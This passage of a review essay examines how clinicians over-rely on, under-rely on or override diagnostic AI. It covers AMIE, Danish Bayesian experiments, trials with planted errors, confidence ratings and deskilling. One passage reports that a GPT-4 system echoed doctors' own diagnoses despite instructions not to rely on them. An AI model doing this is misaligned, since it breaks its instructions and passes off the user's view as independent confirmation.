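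If real courts judge doctors the same way, doctors will have a reason to accept standard advice even when they suspect it is wrong for the patient. A written reason for an override might help, but the experiment didn't test that.

### An AI that interviews the patient first

Google's Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer (AMIE) is a chatbot based on a large language model. It asks patients about their symptoms and suggests possible diagnoses, whereas the Singapore AI gave doctors a result about one image. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested AMIE at a primary care practice in Boston between April and November 2025. Google's parent company funded the study, and many of the authors worked for Google.

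One hundred adults completed a text chat with AMIE up to five days before an urgent care appointment, and 98 attended the appointment. Each of the 100 had one main complaint and did not need emergency care. The study excluded pregnant patients and those seeking help with mental health.

A physician watched every chat live and could stop it if there was a risk of harm or if the patient became very distressed or asked to stop. The supervisors never had to stop a chat, but they stepped in with a comment three times, once to correct AMIE's claim that a past operation was still to come. They also spoke to each patient afterwards to clear up any errors. The study therefore shows that AMIE could work safely under close supervision with patients whom staff had already screened.

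### Agreement with the clinicians

Eight weeks after the appointment, three physicians worked out each patient's final diagnosis from the medical record. AMIE's list included that diagnosis, or something very close, in 88 of 98 cases (90%). The match was among the first three suggestions in 73 cases (75%) and first in 55 (56%).

In 35 cases, the final diagnosis was the clinician's own judgement, with no test or specialist to confirm it. The clinician might have read AMIE's list first, so AMIE's influence could explain some of the agreement between the list and the final diagnosis. The 46 diagnoses confirmed by a test are a better check. AMIE did slightly worse on those, though the difference could easily be due to chance and the cases may have been harder.

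AMIE also wrote a management plan for each patient, but the clinicians never saw it. The study compared the quality of AMIE's plans with that of the clinicians' plans, but didn't count how often the two agreed. Physicians who didn't know which plan was which preferred the clinician's in 26 cases and AMIE's in 25, and rated them equal in 47. They found the plans similarly safe and appropriate, but judged the clinicians' plans more practical and better value.

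Clinicians could examine the patient, read the medical record and use AMIE's summary, so it's hardly surprising that their plans were more practical. Brodeur's team also reports that evaluators correctly identified the source in only 59% of cases. But evaluators guessed in only 84% of cases, and about 70% of those guesses were right, so the blinding was weaker than the 59% suggests.

### What clinicians did with the summary

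Clinicians received the transcript and a summary, including the possible diagnoses. They returned surveys for 60 of the 98 visits, and in 16 of those they said they hadn't had a chance to review the material, which is non-use rather than overriding. AMIE was separate from the medical record, so staff had to email each transcript, and some clinicians disliked having to prepare for the same patient twice.

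Clinicians called the material helpful in 33 of the other 44 surveys. They said they trusted it in 28 and distrusted it in one. In 25, they thought it had definitely or probably changed what they did in the visit. Ten clinicians who saw many of the patients said in interviews that they could spend less time gathering information and more time checking it.

None of this shows whether the clinicians set aside the right suggestions. A clinician who rejected a wrong diagnosis from AMIE's list and one who adopted it could both report a change in behaviour. The survey asked for the clinician's own list of possible diagnoses only after the visit, so Brodeur and colleagues couldn't tell what the clinician would have thought without AMIE. Some supervisors worried about anchoring, in which a clinician sticks too closely to the first diagnosis they see.

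Showing clinicians AMIE's confidence probably wouldn't have helped them decide whether to accept or override its diagnoses. Its confidence rose during the chats whether or not its leading diagnosis was right, and was no higher in the successful cases than in the others.

### Clinicians' views elsewhere

Some clinicians in Bogdanffy and colleagues' synthesis wanted to stay in charge of the AI, and both pilots kept clinicians in charge. Several in the synthesis also feared over-reliance, but neither pilot measured how often clinicians followed a wrong AI result. Clinicians in the synthesis disagreed about whether AI could be trusted at all, whereas those in the pilots were mostly positive.

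The difference may come from using a real tool with safeguards. It may also reflect the age of the evidence. The synthesis covers research published up to February 2024, and some of its studies looked at much simpler software between 2003 and 2013. Many clinicians in the synthesis wanted AI built into the systems they already used. The Singapore doctors had that and praised how easily they could open the results, while the Boston clinicians relied on emails that sometimes went unread.

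## Experiments in which the right answer is known

Brodeur and colleagues couldn't tell what the Boston clinicians would have thought without the chatbot's summary, and they often had no test to show who was right. Written cases avoid both problems. Researchers know the correct diagnosis, can ask for the clinician's own answer before showing the AI's, and can decide in advance when the AI will be wrong, so they can count over-reliance and under-reliance directly.

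Clinicians working from written cases also can't examine the patient or ask another question, and often can't wait and see. In *How decontextualised risk information affects clinicians’ understanding of risk and uncertainty* (Burns, Shephard and colleagues, 2025), nine British GPs talked through cases of apparently low-risk patients and then saw a worrying test result or risk score they hadn't asked for. Clinicians in pilot sessions had often chosen to wait or repeat the test, so the researchers used possible diagnoses too urgent for either.

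A wrong answer to a written case can't harm a patient or lead to a lawsuit. The British GPs talked about fearing both. One said an unwanted result hadn't changed the likely diagnosis, "but it still changes how you feel about the consultation". Some felt pushed into tests or referrals they thought unnecessary, while others were prepared to override the result. These results didn't come from AI, but an AI alert could easily have the same effect. Experiments may therefore understate how often clinicians act on alerts they don't believe.

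### How far a result should change a doctor's mind

A doctor who thinks a patient probably has an infection should become more confident after a positive test and less confident after a negative one. Bayes' rule gives the size of the change. It is easiest to use with odds, meaning the probability that the patient has the disease divided by the probability that they don't:

$$\text{Odds after the result} = \text{odds before} \times \text{likelihood ratio}$$

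The likelihood ratio is how many times as common a result is in people with the disease as in people without it. For a test with 80% sensitivity and 60% specificity, a positive result has a ratio of 80% to 40%, or 2. A negative result has a ratio of 20% to 60%, or one-third.

Suppose a doctor puts the chance of infection at 60%, which is odds of 1.5. A positive result doubles the odds to 3, or a probability of 75%. A negative result cuts the odds from 1.5 to 0.5, or a probability of 33%. The negative result should lower the doctor's estimate by 27 percentage points, while the positive one should raise it by only 15, because the test is better at ruling infection out than at confirming it.

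### The Danish experiment

In *AI Adoption by Human Experts*, Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich (2026) used this rule to test 372 primary care physicians in Denmark. Each doctor read six cases of women aged 22 to 35 with urinary symptoms, estimated the probability of a bacterial infection, and said whether they would prescribe antibiotics. They then saw a positive or negative result, chosen at random, and answered again.

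One group of 193 doctors received a result from a dipstick, a quick urine test they already knew well. The other 179 doctors received a result from an imaginary AI tool that used the patient's medical records and dipstick result to predict what a laboratory would find. The researchers told both groups that their test had a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 60%. The invented patients had no true diagnosis, so the "right answer" was how much the doctor should have changed their estimate.

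The dipstick moved doctors' estimates by an average of 18.5 percentage points. The AI moved them by 7.6 points less, or 41% less. Much of the gap came from doctors who largely ignored the AI. About 34% of the AI group changed their estimates by less than three points in most of their cases, compared with 7% of the dipstick group.

Huang and colleagues also estimated how much weight doctors gave each kind of result, on a scale where 1 matches Bayes' rule and lower numbers mean too little weight. Doctors weighted dipstick results almost correctly, at 1.07 for positive results and 1.12 for negative ones. They gave positive AI results a weight of 0.87 and negative ones only 0.55. The following table applies these weights to a doctor who starts at 60%. It also accounts for the researchers' finding that doctors gave slightly too little weight to their own first estimate.

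| Result | Bayes' rule | After the dipstick | After the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Positive** | 75% | 75% | 72% |
| **Negative** | 33% | 29% | 44% |

The doctors' biggest error was therefore not being reassured by a negative AI result. Even those who used the AI gave its negative results too little weight (0.77) and its positive results somewhat too much (1.26). Huang and colleagues think this is because doctors learn in training that a negative leukocyte dipstick is good at ruling out infection, but they had no such rule for the AI and couldn't work one out from its sensitivity and specificity alone.

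Some caution about the AI may have been reasonable. Bayes' rule assumes the stated accuracy is correct, so doctors who doubted the figures had reason to revise their estimates less. Accuracy in practice can differ from the published figures, as it did with the AI stethoscope. The AI had also used information the doctors already had, such as whether the patient had diabetes, so part of its result may not have been new to them.

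Doctors who ignored the AI tended to say they were sceptical of it ("I don't trust AI yet," one wrote) or couldn't see how it worked. Their clinics used less technology, but they otherwise prescribed much as their colleagues did. None of the doctors mentioned legal liability, though the GPs in Britain did. Danish doctors rarely face malpractice claims, so fear of being sued can't explain much of this under-reliance.

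The doctors' caution also affected treatment. Among doctors who had planned to prescribe antibiotics, 40% dropped the plan after a negative dipstick, and the share was 15 percentage points lower after a negative AI result. Positive results from the dipstick and the AI led to similar prescribing. If doctors behaved the same way in practice, replacing the dipstick with an equally accurate AI would increase antibiotic prescribing.

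### Counting the same evidence twice

In the second part of the experiment, doctors saw an AI result and a dipstick result together for three low-risk patients. The two results always agreed. Researchers told about half of the doctors that the AI had already used the dipstick result, and told the rest that it hadn't.

Whether the AI had already used the dipstick result should have made a clear difference. A doctor who starts at 20% and sees a positive result from the AI used in the first part should move to 33%. If the AI hasn't used the dipstick, which in this part had a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 50%, a positive dipstick should raise the estimate further, to 41%. If the AI has already used it, the doctor should stay at 33%. But both groups changed their estimates by about 21 points on average, and the two averages differed by only 0.2 points.

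Doctors also acted on the repeated evidence. After a positive AI result alone, they prescribed antibiotics in 8.5% of comparable cases. When they also saw the positive dipstick that the AI had already used, they prescribed them in 17%. This comparison rests on only 130 decisions, but doctors could easily count the same evidence twice in a clinic. Penda's AI Consult, for instance, read the clinician's notes, so if it agreed with a diagnosis, it might partly have been repeating what the clinician had written.

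The Danish doctors therefore relied too little on the AI when they saw its result on its own, and gave too much weight to the combined evidence when a familiar test agreed with it. Telling them to trust AI more would help with the first problem but could make the second worse.

### Asking doctors whether the AI is right

A simple remedy is to make doctors judge the AI's output before they use it. Sakamoto, Harada and Shimizu tested this in *Facilitating Trust Calibration in Artificial Intelligence–Driven Diagnostic Decision Support Systems* (2024). Their 20 participants were fairly junior generalists linked to a Japanese university hospital department that takes difficult referrals, so they weren't typical primary care doctors.

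Each doctor read 20 cases based on real patients. An AI had taken the patient's history and listed ten possible diagnoses, and the doctor had three minutes to name up to three. The right diagnosis was on the AI's list in half of the cases. This was close to the AI's actual rate of 45% among the 381 patients from whom the researchers chose the cases, all of whom had needed hospital admission within a month.

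Ten of the doctors were also asked to say whether the correct diagnosis was on the list. They got 41.5% of the cases right, compared with 46% for the ten who weren't asked. The study was small and the difference could easily be due to chance, but the confidence interval rules out an improvement of more than about four percentage points, so the question probably did little good.

The answers show why. Each of the ten doctors judged ten good lists and ten bad ones.

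| | Diagnosis was on the list | Diagnosis was not on the list |
|---|---|---|
| **Doctor thought it was** | 87 | 64 |
| **Doctor thought it was not** | 13 | 36 |

Doctors accepted 64 of the 100 lists that lacked the right diagnosis. The other group never answered the question, so we can't tell whether asking it made doctors more or less likely to accept such a list. Doctors who accepted a list didn't necessarily choose a wrong diagnosis from it.

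Doctors who correctly judged whether the AI's list contained the right diagnosis got the diagnosis right 54.5% of the time, compared with 20.8% when they misjudged it. Sakamoto and colleagues suggest that better calibration could improve diagnosis. But doctors may judge the list correctly because they already know the diagnosis. A doctor who recognises appendicitis can easily check whether it is on the list, while a doctor who has no idea what is wrong can only guess. Asking doctors to judge the list gives them no new information about whether it is right.

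### Deciding before seeing the AI

Another common suggestion is that doctors should commit to their own answer first. This suggestion became more pressing after *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), an early trial of language models with family, internal and emergency medicine physicians. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that the trial had 50 participants, and that those with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on written cases, compared with 74% for those without. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the unaided group.

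The doctors would apparently have done much better by copying GPT-4's answers. This looks like severe under-reliance, but some doctors may have got worse advice than the researchers did when testing the model alone, because they had to write their own prompts.

*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) used the same cases but gave doctors a customised GPT-4 that needed much less skill to use. Doctors pasted in the case, and the system gave its own analysis and compared it with theirs. The participants were 70 American physicians, 68 in internal medicine and only two in family medicine.

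The researchers randomly assigned 27 doctors to see the AI's opinion first and 43 to write their own answers first. The average scores were 85% for AI-first and 82% for AI-second, compared with 75% for the answers that the second group wrote before seeing the AI. The AI alone averaged 87%. (The abstract gives 90%, which appears to be the median.)

The overall difference between AI-first and AI-second could have been due to chance, but the AI-first group scored about nine points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps. Deciding before seeing the AI's answer didn't improve doctors' performance and may have reduced it, at least with an AI this accurate. Deciding first might work better with a weaker AI, because the doctor's own answer would more often be worth keeping.

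The AI's second opinion also wasn't fully independent. Doctors in that group pasted their answers into the system along with the case, and the AI sometimes repeated those answers even though the researchers had instructed it not to rely on them. In a sample of cases, all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses appeared in the AI's analysis 48% of the time, compared with 3% when the AI went first. A doctor could easily mistake this repetition for confirmation, much as the Danish doctors counted the dipstick result twice. The obvious fix is to record the doctor's answer without showing it to the AI.

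Doctors can over-rely on AI even when they answer before seeing its output. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 dermatology physicians answered questions before seeing an AI's answer. In 17 of the 48 cases where the doctor was initially right and the AI was wrong, the doctor switched to a wrong answer.

### Advice with planted errors

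Everett and colleagues' scores combine the benefit of good advice with the harm of bad advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025) isolates the harm. The researchers recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training, which included how to evaluate AI output critically. The paper does not specify that these physicians work in primary care. They all diagnosed six written cases and could consult advice from GPT-4o. For half of them, the researchers deliberately put errors into the advice for three of the cases. The protocol, *Trust or Verify?*, describes these as subtle but serious errors that trained doctors should be able to spot.

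Despite their training, doctors whose AI advice contained planted errors scored 73.3%, compared with 84.9% for those given error-free advice. The adjusted difference was 14 points (95% interval 8 to 20). If all of the harm came from the three altered cases, the errors lowered scores on those cases by about 28 points. About 70% of participants consulted the AI, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, so the effect on those who read the bad advice was probably larger.

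The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show how often doctors would have made the same mistakes unaided. That matters because a hard case can mislead both the doctor and the AI. Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, dealt with this by running an AI in every consultation but showing its suggestions in only some. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. One of the three authors works for the company that makes the AI.

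The wrong suggestions in this study were the AI's own mistakes. Doctors' first diagnosis matched the wrong suggestion in 29 of 51 consultations (57%) when they could see it and in 19 of 47 (40%) when it was hidden. The difference of about 17 percentage points estimates the AI's influence, so counting every match as over-reliance would overstate that influence more than threefold. Even this difference could be due to chance, since its 95% interval runs from −3 to 37 points.

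Overall, these family doctors included the right diagnosis among their three answers in about 75% of consultations with the AI and 62% without it, after adjustment. But they weren't allowed to look anything up, so the comparison favored the AI more than it would in a clinic.

The benefit seemed concentrated in the hardest cases, and doctors did slightly worse with the AI on the easiest ones. The way Cusacovich and colleagues rated difficulty makes this pattern less convincing. They counted a case as hard if doctors got it wrong in consultations without the AI, and each case had only about three of these consultations. Some cases would have looked hard just by chance, and the AI group would then have appeared to improve on them even if the AI did nothing.

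Planted errors can mislead readers much more when researchers first build up their trust in the AI. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they thought came from a new AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. Very experienced readers' accuracy fell from 82% to 46%. These readers were specialists, so there is little reason to expect a GP to be misled less often when reading an unfamiliar kind of image.

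### Explanations and citations

The evidence mostly suggests that explanations don't keep doctors from following wrong AI advice. *AI Consilium* (2026) reports that in a study by Jabbour and colleagues, systematically biased AI lowered clinicians' accuracy and visual explanations didn't remove the effect. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, showing physicians the model's reasoning didn't reduce the harm from biased answers either.

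A trial with 101 American radiologists looks more favourable. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026), step-by-step reasoning from GPT-4 raised accuracy by 12 percentage points compared with no AI. A diagnosis without an explanation raised it by 5 points and a list of five possible diagnoses by 2.5, but neither gain was statistically significant.

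Radiologists followed wrong diagnoses about 30% of the time when they saw the reasoning and 25% to 31% of the time when they saw no explanation. These figures give little support to Spitzer and colleagues' conclusion that the reasoning helps doctors find the AI's mistakes. The reasoning may have helped mainly by persuading radiologists to accept right answers. When they saw the lists, they followed a wrong first choice 63% to 80% of the time, which is a concern for tools such as AMIE that also give clinicians a list.

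Chanda and colleagues' dermatology experiment shows how one explanation can both help and harm. Their AI cited medical sources, and doctors judged whether each source supported the AI's answer. The table shows how often doctors who first disagreed with the AI's answer changed their minds.

| | No citation seemed to support the AI | At least one seemed to support it |
|---|---|---|
| **Doctor wrong, AI right: adopted the right answer** | 17 of 50 (34%) | 93 of 121 (77%) |
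| **Doctor right, AI wrong: gave up the right answer** | 2 of 25 (8%) | 15 of 23 (65%) |

Doctors had good reason to use the citations, because the AI was right 93% of the time when most of the doctors who checked its citations found support in them, and 66% when they didn't. Overall accuracy rose from 71% to 83%. But when a citation seemed to support a wrong answer, doctors who had the right answer usually abandoned it. The researchers didn't randomise which answers had convincing citations, and some doctors may have judged a citation supportive because the AI had already persuaded them. Even so, citations seem to be a useful reason to trust an answer but a poor safeguard against the remaining errors.

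### Confidence ratings

Doctors could use a rating for each case to decide when to look harder. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026) tested this with 72 AI-trained physicians, again without specifying whether they worked in primary care. All could consult ChatGPT-5.1 on six cases, three of which had planted errors. Half also saw the model's benchmark score and, for each answer, an accuracy rating and a traffic-light signal. The ratings came from three other language models.

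Doctors with the ratings scored 7.6 points higher (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9), the best result for any of these remedies against planted errors. The case-by-case rating probably explains most of the gain, because the Danish doctors also had overall accuracy figures and still misused the AI.

The trial was a favourable test, though. Other models may easily spot an error that a researcher inserted into a good answer, but they may be worse at spotting a natural error on a hard case because they might make the same mistake. For comparison, AMIE's own confidence was no higher when it was right than when it was wrong.

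Errors were also very common in the trial, where half of the AI's answers were wrong. Suppose a traffic light turns red for 80% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones. At the trial's error rate, 100 cases would produce 40 correct red lights and 5 false ones. If only 5% of answers were wrong, they would produce 4 correct red lights and 9 or 10 false ones. Most red lights would then be false, giving doctors good reason to doubt the warning as well as the AI.

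Huang and colleagues instead suggest designing the AI around the mistakes doctors make. The Danish doctors treated positive and negative AI results as equally informative, so a developer could make this true by choosing a threshold where sensitivity and specificity are equal. Doctors would then need no special rule to interpret the result. But lowering sensitivity to match specificity would make the AI miss more infections, so the change would be worthwhile only if better use of the results made up for that.

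## Whether clinicians' reliance improves with experience

Most of the doctors in these experiments had never used the AI they were judging. A clinician who works with the same tool for years might learn when to trust its results. Learning this requires enough cases, outcomes that show whether the AI was right, feedback that arrives while the clinician still remembers the patient, and a tool that stays the same.

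### How many cases it takes

Suppose a GP wants to know whether a tool is right 90% of the time or only 80%. By the usual statistical standards, the GP should have at most a 5% chance of seeing a difference from 80% when there is none, and an 80% chance of noticing if the true figure is 90%. The number of cases required is

$$n = \left(\frac{1.96\sqrt{0.8 \times 0.2} + 0.84\sqrt{0.9 \times 0.1}}{0.9 - 0.8}\right)^2 \approx 107$$

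Users of the AI stethoscope in London averaged about 13 examinations a year, so a GP would need about eight years to collect 107 cases, even if they learned the outcome of every one. The GP could form an impression sooner, but it would be unreliable. Over 13 cases, a tool that is right 80% of the time has nearly a one-in-four chance of making at most one mistake, and so appearing more than 90% accurate.

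Learning how often the tool misses disease takes far longer, because only patients with the disease count. Telling 90% sensitivity from 80% also takes about 107 such patients, and at a prevalence of 2% the GP would have to examine about 5,350 people to find them. A blood test or scan soon reveals a false alarm, but the GP hears about a wrongly cleared patient only if that patient comes back ill. So GPs mostly learn the tool's positive predictive value from experience, and when the disease is rare they will see a long run of false alarms even from a tool worth following.

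Colleagues could learn faster by pooling their cases. The average practice in the stethoscope trial made about 133 recordings a year, so it could reach 107 in ten months if it followed up every patient. Penda's clinicians each had roughly 390 visits during the 11-week rollout of AI Consult's second version, but most of those visits had no recorded outcome.

Even a clinician who learned the outcomes of 107 cases could estimate only the tool's overall accuracy. A tool that is 90% accurate would make about 11 errors in those cases, probably too few to show whether it is less accurate with noisy recordings or older patients. Clinicians need to know this to judge which results to override.

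### Judging the AI by one's own opinion

Clinicians who don't learn the outcome may count the AI as wrong whenever it disagrees with them. Suppose a GP is right in 80 of 100 yes-or-no cases, the AI is right in 90, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will disagree in 26 cases, and the AI will be right in 18 of those. A GP who counts all 26 as AI errors will estimate its accuracy at 74%. A GP who is right in only 70 cases has more to gain from the AI but will rate it lower, at 66%, because they will disagree with it in 34 cases.

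Agreement is also misleading. In this example, the first GP and the AI are both wrong in two cases, and the GP would count these as successes for the AI. There would be more such cases if the GP and the AI found the same patients difficult to diagnose.

In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians diagnosed ear images before and after seeing an AI's answer. Their first diagnosis differed from the AI's in 499 of 1,300 readings. They switched to the AI's answer in 395 of these, and 379 of the switches were correct, so the AI was right in at least 76% of the disagreements. The clinicians included ear specialists, who presumably had better grounds for disagreeing than a GP would.

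### More use, more agreement and better discrimination

"Growing trust" can mean that clinicians use a tool more, agree with it more often, or get better at telling its right results from its wrong ones. Only the third means that they have learned which results to reject. In the invented example below, the AI is right in 80 of 100 yes-or-no cases.

| | At first | Later, with more agreement | Later, with better discrimination |
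|---|---|---|---|
| **Right results accepted (of 80)** | 60 | 72 | 68 |
| **Wrong results accepted (of 20)** | 12 | 18 | 4 |
| **Agreement with the AI** | 72% | 90% | 72% |
| **Correct final decisions** | 68 | 74 | 84 |

Agreeing with the AI more often helps here because the AI is usually right, but the clinician no longer catches most of its mistakes. Getting better at telling its correct results from its wrong ones helps much more, without changing how often the clinician agrees with it.

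Use is the easiest of the three to record. It rose in Kenya and fell in British general practice, but neither trend shows whether clinicians were rejecting the right results. Speed doesn't show this either. In *Prospective multi-centre evaluation of guideline−based artificial intelligence to streamline multidisciplinary tumour board*, the share of hospital doctors who reached a decision within 30 minutes rose from 40% after three months with an AI to 68% after six. They may have become familiar with the software or been checking it less.

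Attitudes can move either way after hands-on use. *From Tool to Teammate*, an earlier report of Everett and colleagues' trial, found that the share of doctors open to using AI for complex reasoning rose from 91% to 99%. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, clinicians estimated fetal age from scans with an AI's help, and their comfort using such tools fell from 4.3 to 3.5 out of 5. Repeated measurements often cover only a short period. *DR. INFO at the Point of Care* (2026) asked 28 physicians to rate an AI assistant every day for five days. It found no clear trend, but only ten physicians completed all five days.

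Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026), in *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, tracked how often readers agreed with a commercial AI's findings over three months. Four readers at each of two NHS trusts reviewed 180 chest X-rays over ten sessions, accepting or rejecting the AI's findings. At one trust, experienced radiographers accepted about 72% of the results, with no upward trend. At the other, senior radiology trainees' acceptance rose from about 71% in the first session to 83% in the tenth, according to a model fitted to their decisions.

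Luis and colleagues had no correct answers to compare with the readers' decisions, so they couldn't tell better calibration from automation bias. However, the readers couldn't see the original radiology reports either, so they had little to help them learn when the AI was wrong. The trainees also fitted the reviews around clinical and on-call work, while the radiographers had time set aside, so haste is a plausible explanation. Chance is another, since one trainee's agreement rose and another's fell, but neither changed enough to rule it out.

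### After errors and feedback

Choudhury's experiment is closer to primary care and gave participants the feedback that clinics usually lack. Participants judged 21 cases in one sitting and learned after each one whether the AI had been right. They also gained or lost points. The AI's first four recommendations were right and the next two were wrong.

In one of the two sets of cases, average trust rose from 5.0 to 5.4 out of 7 over the first four recommendations, then dropped to 3.6 at the first wrong one. Participants gave each rating before they learned the answer, so the drop shows that they found the recommendation doubtful, not that they had learned it was wrong. Trust declined over the whole session in that set but not in the other.

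Participants in the study by Choudhury and colleagues showed little sign of learning during the session. The reported counts imply that they accepted the first wrong recommendation 41% of the time and later wrong ones 51% of the time, though the later cases may have been harder. The gap in their trust between right and wrong recommendations didn't clearly widen either. In an exploratory analysis, this gap was wider among participants with more than ten years in their field, so clinical experience may have helped them more than the feedback they received.

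The timing of errors can matter as well as their number. *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (2026) describes research on repeated legal decisions in which the timing of errors affected trust. Choudhury and colleagues discuss other experiments in which people who started with a poorly performing system were slow to trust it again. Two GPs using the same tool might therefore form different opinions of it if one of them encountered an error in the first week.

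In *Adjust for Trust* (2025), participants answer alone, see the AI's answer and confidence, make a final decision, learn which answer was right, and then rate their trust in the AI again. Repeating this sequence with clinicians over several months would show whether they were accepting the AI's answers more often or getting better at judging which ones to accept.

### After an update

An AI update can make what a clinician has learned about the old version harmful, even if the new version is more accurate. Suppose 15 of every 100 recordings are noisy, and a GP has learned to reject the AI's yes-or-no result for those.

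| | Errors in 15 noisy recordings | Errors in 85 clear recordings | AI alone, correct | GP, correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Old version** | 8 | 2 | 90 | 91 |
| **New version** | 2 | 4 | 94 | 83 |

The GP's rule was slightly useful with the old version of the AI. With the new version, the GP would reject 13 correct results for every two wrong ones by following it. At 13 examinations a year, the GP would see about two noisy recordings and could take a very long time to notice that the rule no longer helps.

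Researchers seem to have done little to track how clinicians' reliance changes when a real AI system is updated. The AI suppliers made no updates during Luis and colleagues' study. Penda's move to the second version of AI Consult changed both the advice and when it appeared, so a before-and-after comparison couldn't isolate the effect of better advice. The essay *Not someone, but something* (2025) argues that trust falters when models change without explanation, and that clinicians need ways to follow the changes. In the example above, telling the GP that the AI could now read noisy recordings would help more than saying that its accuracy had risen to 94%.

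### Whether clinicians lose the skill to override

A clinician can override the AI well only if they can judge the case without it. Regular use could weaken that ability if the clinician practises it less or pays less attention.

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a specialist examines the bowel with a camera. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced specialists at four Polish centres. In late 2021 the centres introduced an AI that marks possible growths on the screen, and the date of each examination determined whether it was used. The researchers compared 795 examinations from the three months before the AI was introduced with 648 done without it in the three months after. The share in which the specialist found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous,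 fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

The patients before and after were different people, though adjusting for age and sex barely changed the result. A bigger problem is that Poland suspended its bowel screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study, including those with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. Busier specialists may have looked less carefully, and the study had no data on how long they spent looking. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, also notes that it is unclear whether the later patients examined without AI were chosen at random.

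Even with AI, specialists found adenomas in 25.3% of the later examinations, a smaller share than they had found without it before. That difference could be due to chance, but it makes it more plausible that the patients or the pace had changed. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, urges caution about blaming AI alone. *Augmentation or erosion?* classes the finding as a "signal", its term for evidence from a single study or a design open to confounding.

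If the AI did cause the fall, lost attention seems more likely than lost skill, since these specialists averaged nearly 28 years of experience and the change took only months. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the specialists became less focused. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter with the same title as the study, argue that clinicians may shift their attention to other parts of the job, which isn't necessarily harmful. They recommend regular practice with the AI switched off.

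In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) found no lasting loss of skill among 13 Norwegian endoscopists who performed 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. The Polish figures in the table are for adenomas, while the Norwegian figures are for polyps of at least 5 mm.

| | Before AI | With AI | Without AI afterwards |
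|---|---|---|---|
| **Poland, experienced** | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| **Norway, experienced** | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| **Norway, less experienced** | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The Polish study measured performance on days without AI while the centres were still using it on other days, whereas the Norwegian study measured it after the AI had been removed. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may therefore be temporary. The less experienced Norwegian endoscopists did better with the AI, but they kept almost none of the gain after adjustment for differences between endoscopists. Some of them did very few examinations in the last phase, so the study could have missed a modest lasting effect.

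These results apply only partly to primary care. A GP who could never detect a weak heart from an ECG can't lose that skill, but also has little basis for overriding the AI. Skill loss is more plausible in tasks that non-specialists do every day, such as listening to hearts or working out a diagnosis from a patient's history. The order of work probably matters too. Penda's clinicians write a diagnosis before the AI comments on it, so they keep practising, whereas the colonoscopy AI marks growths while the specialist is still looking. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) reports a US survey in which 70% of nurses and 77% of physicians worried about losing skills through over-reliance on AI, but their worry isn't evidence that this is happening.

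### Whether clinicians learn from the AI

Clinicians could also learn from an AI that points out what they have missed. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) found that endoscopists who had trained with AI later performed better on quality measures than those who had trained conventionally. The study was retrospective and included only six people, so differences in talent could easily explain the result.

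*Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026) describes a larger study, which followed 53 endoscopists for three years. In examinations without AI, those who started with high detection rates kept improving, while those who started with low rates showed no significant change. The better endoscopists might have improved anyway. Still, the pattern suggests that exposure to AI may not bring weaker clinicians up to standard.

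How people use feedback may matter more than how much they get. *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* cites a study in which chess players improved or stagnated depending on how they chose to engage with AI feedback. Similarly, a clinician may learn more from an alert by trying to work out why it appeared than by simply changing the prescription.

Penda's clinicians triggered fewer initial red alerts as the rollout went on. Their care may have improved, or they may only have learned to write notes that triggered fewer alerts. Penda could find out by hiding the alerts on a few randomly chosen days and having observers grade the consultations rather than the notes. If clinicians who had used the tool for months gave better care on those days than colleagues who had never had it, they would have learned something from the tool that they could still apply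 without it.

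## Accuracy-only and human-centred evaluation compared

Most research on medical AI ends before the AI reaches the clinic, which is where clinicians learn from it, override it or stop opening it. Naye and colleagues note that most studies of AI decision support develop a model and test it on selected data. These are accuracy-only evaluations, which compare the AI's output with a reference standard. A human-centred evaluation studies the AI together with the people who use it, their workflow and their setting.

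| | Accuracy-only | Human-centred |
|---|---|---|
| **Question** | How often is the AI right? | What happens when clinicians have the AI? |
| **Unit studied** | An image, recording or written case | A clinician, consultation or clinic |
| **Data** | AI outputs and a reference standard | Observation, interviews, software logs and patient records |
| **Failures it can detect** | Missed disease, false alarms, poor results in some groups of patients | Non-use, ignored or misread results, delays, flags that nobody follows up |

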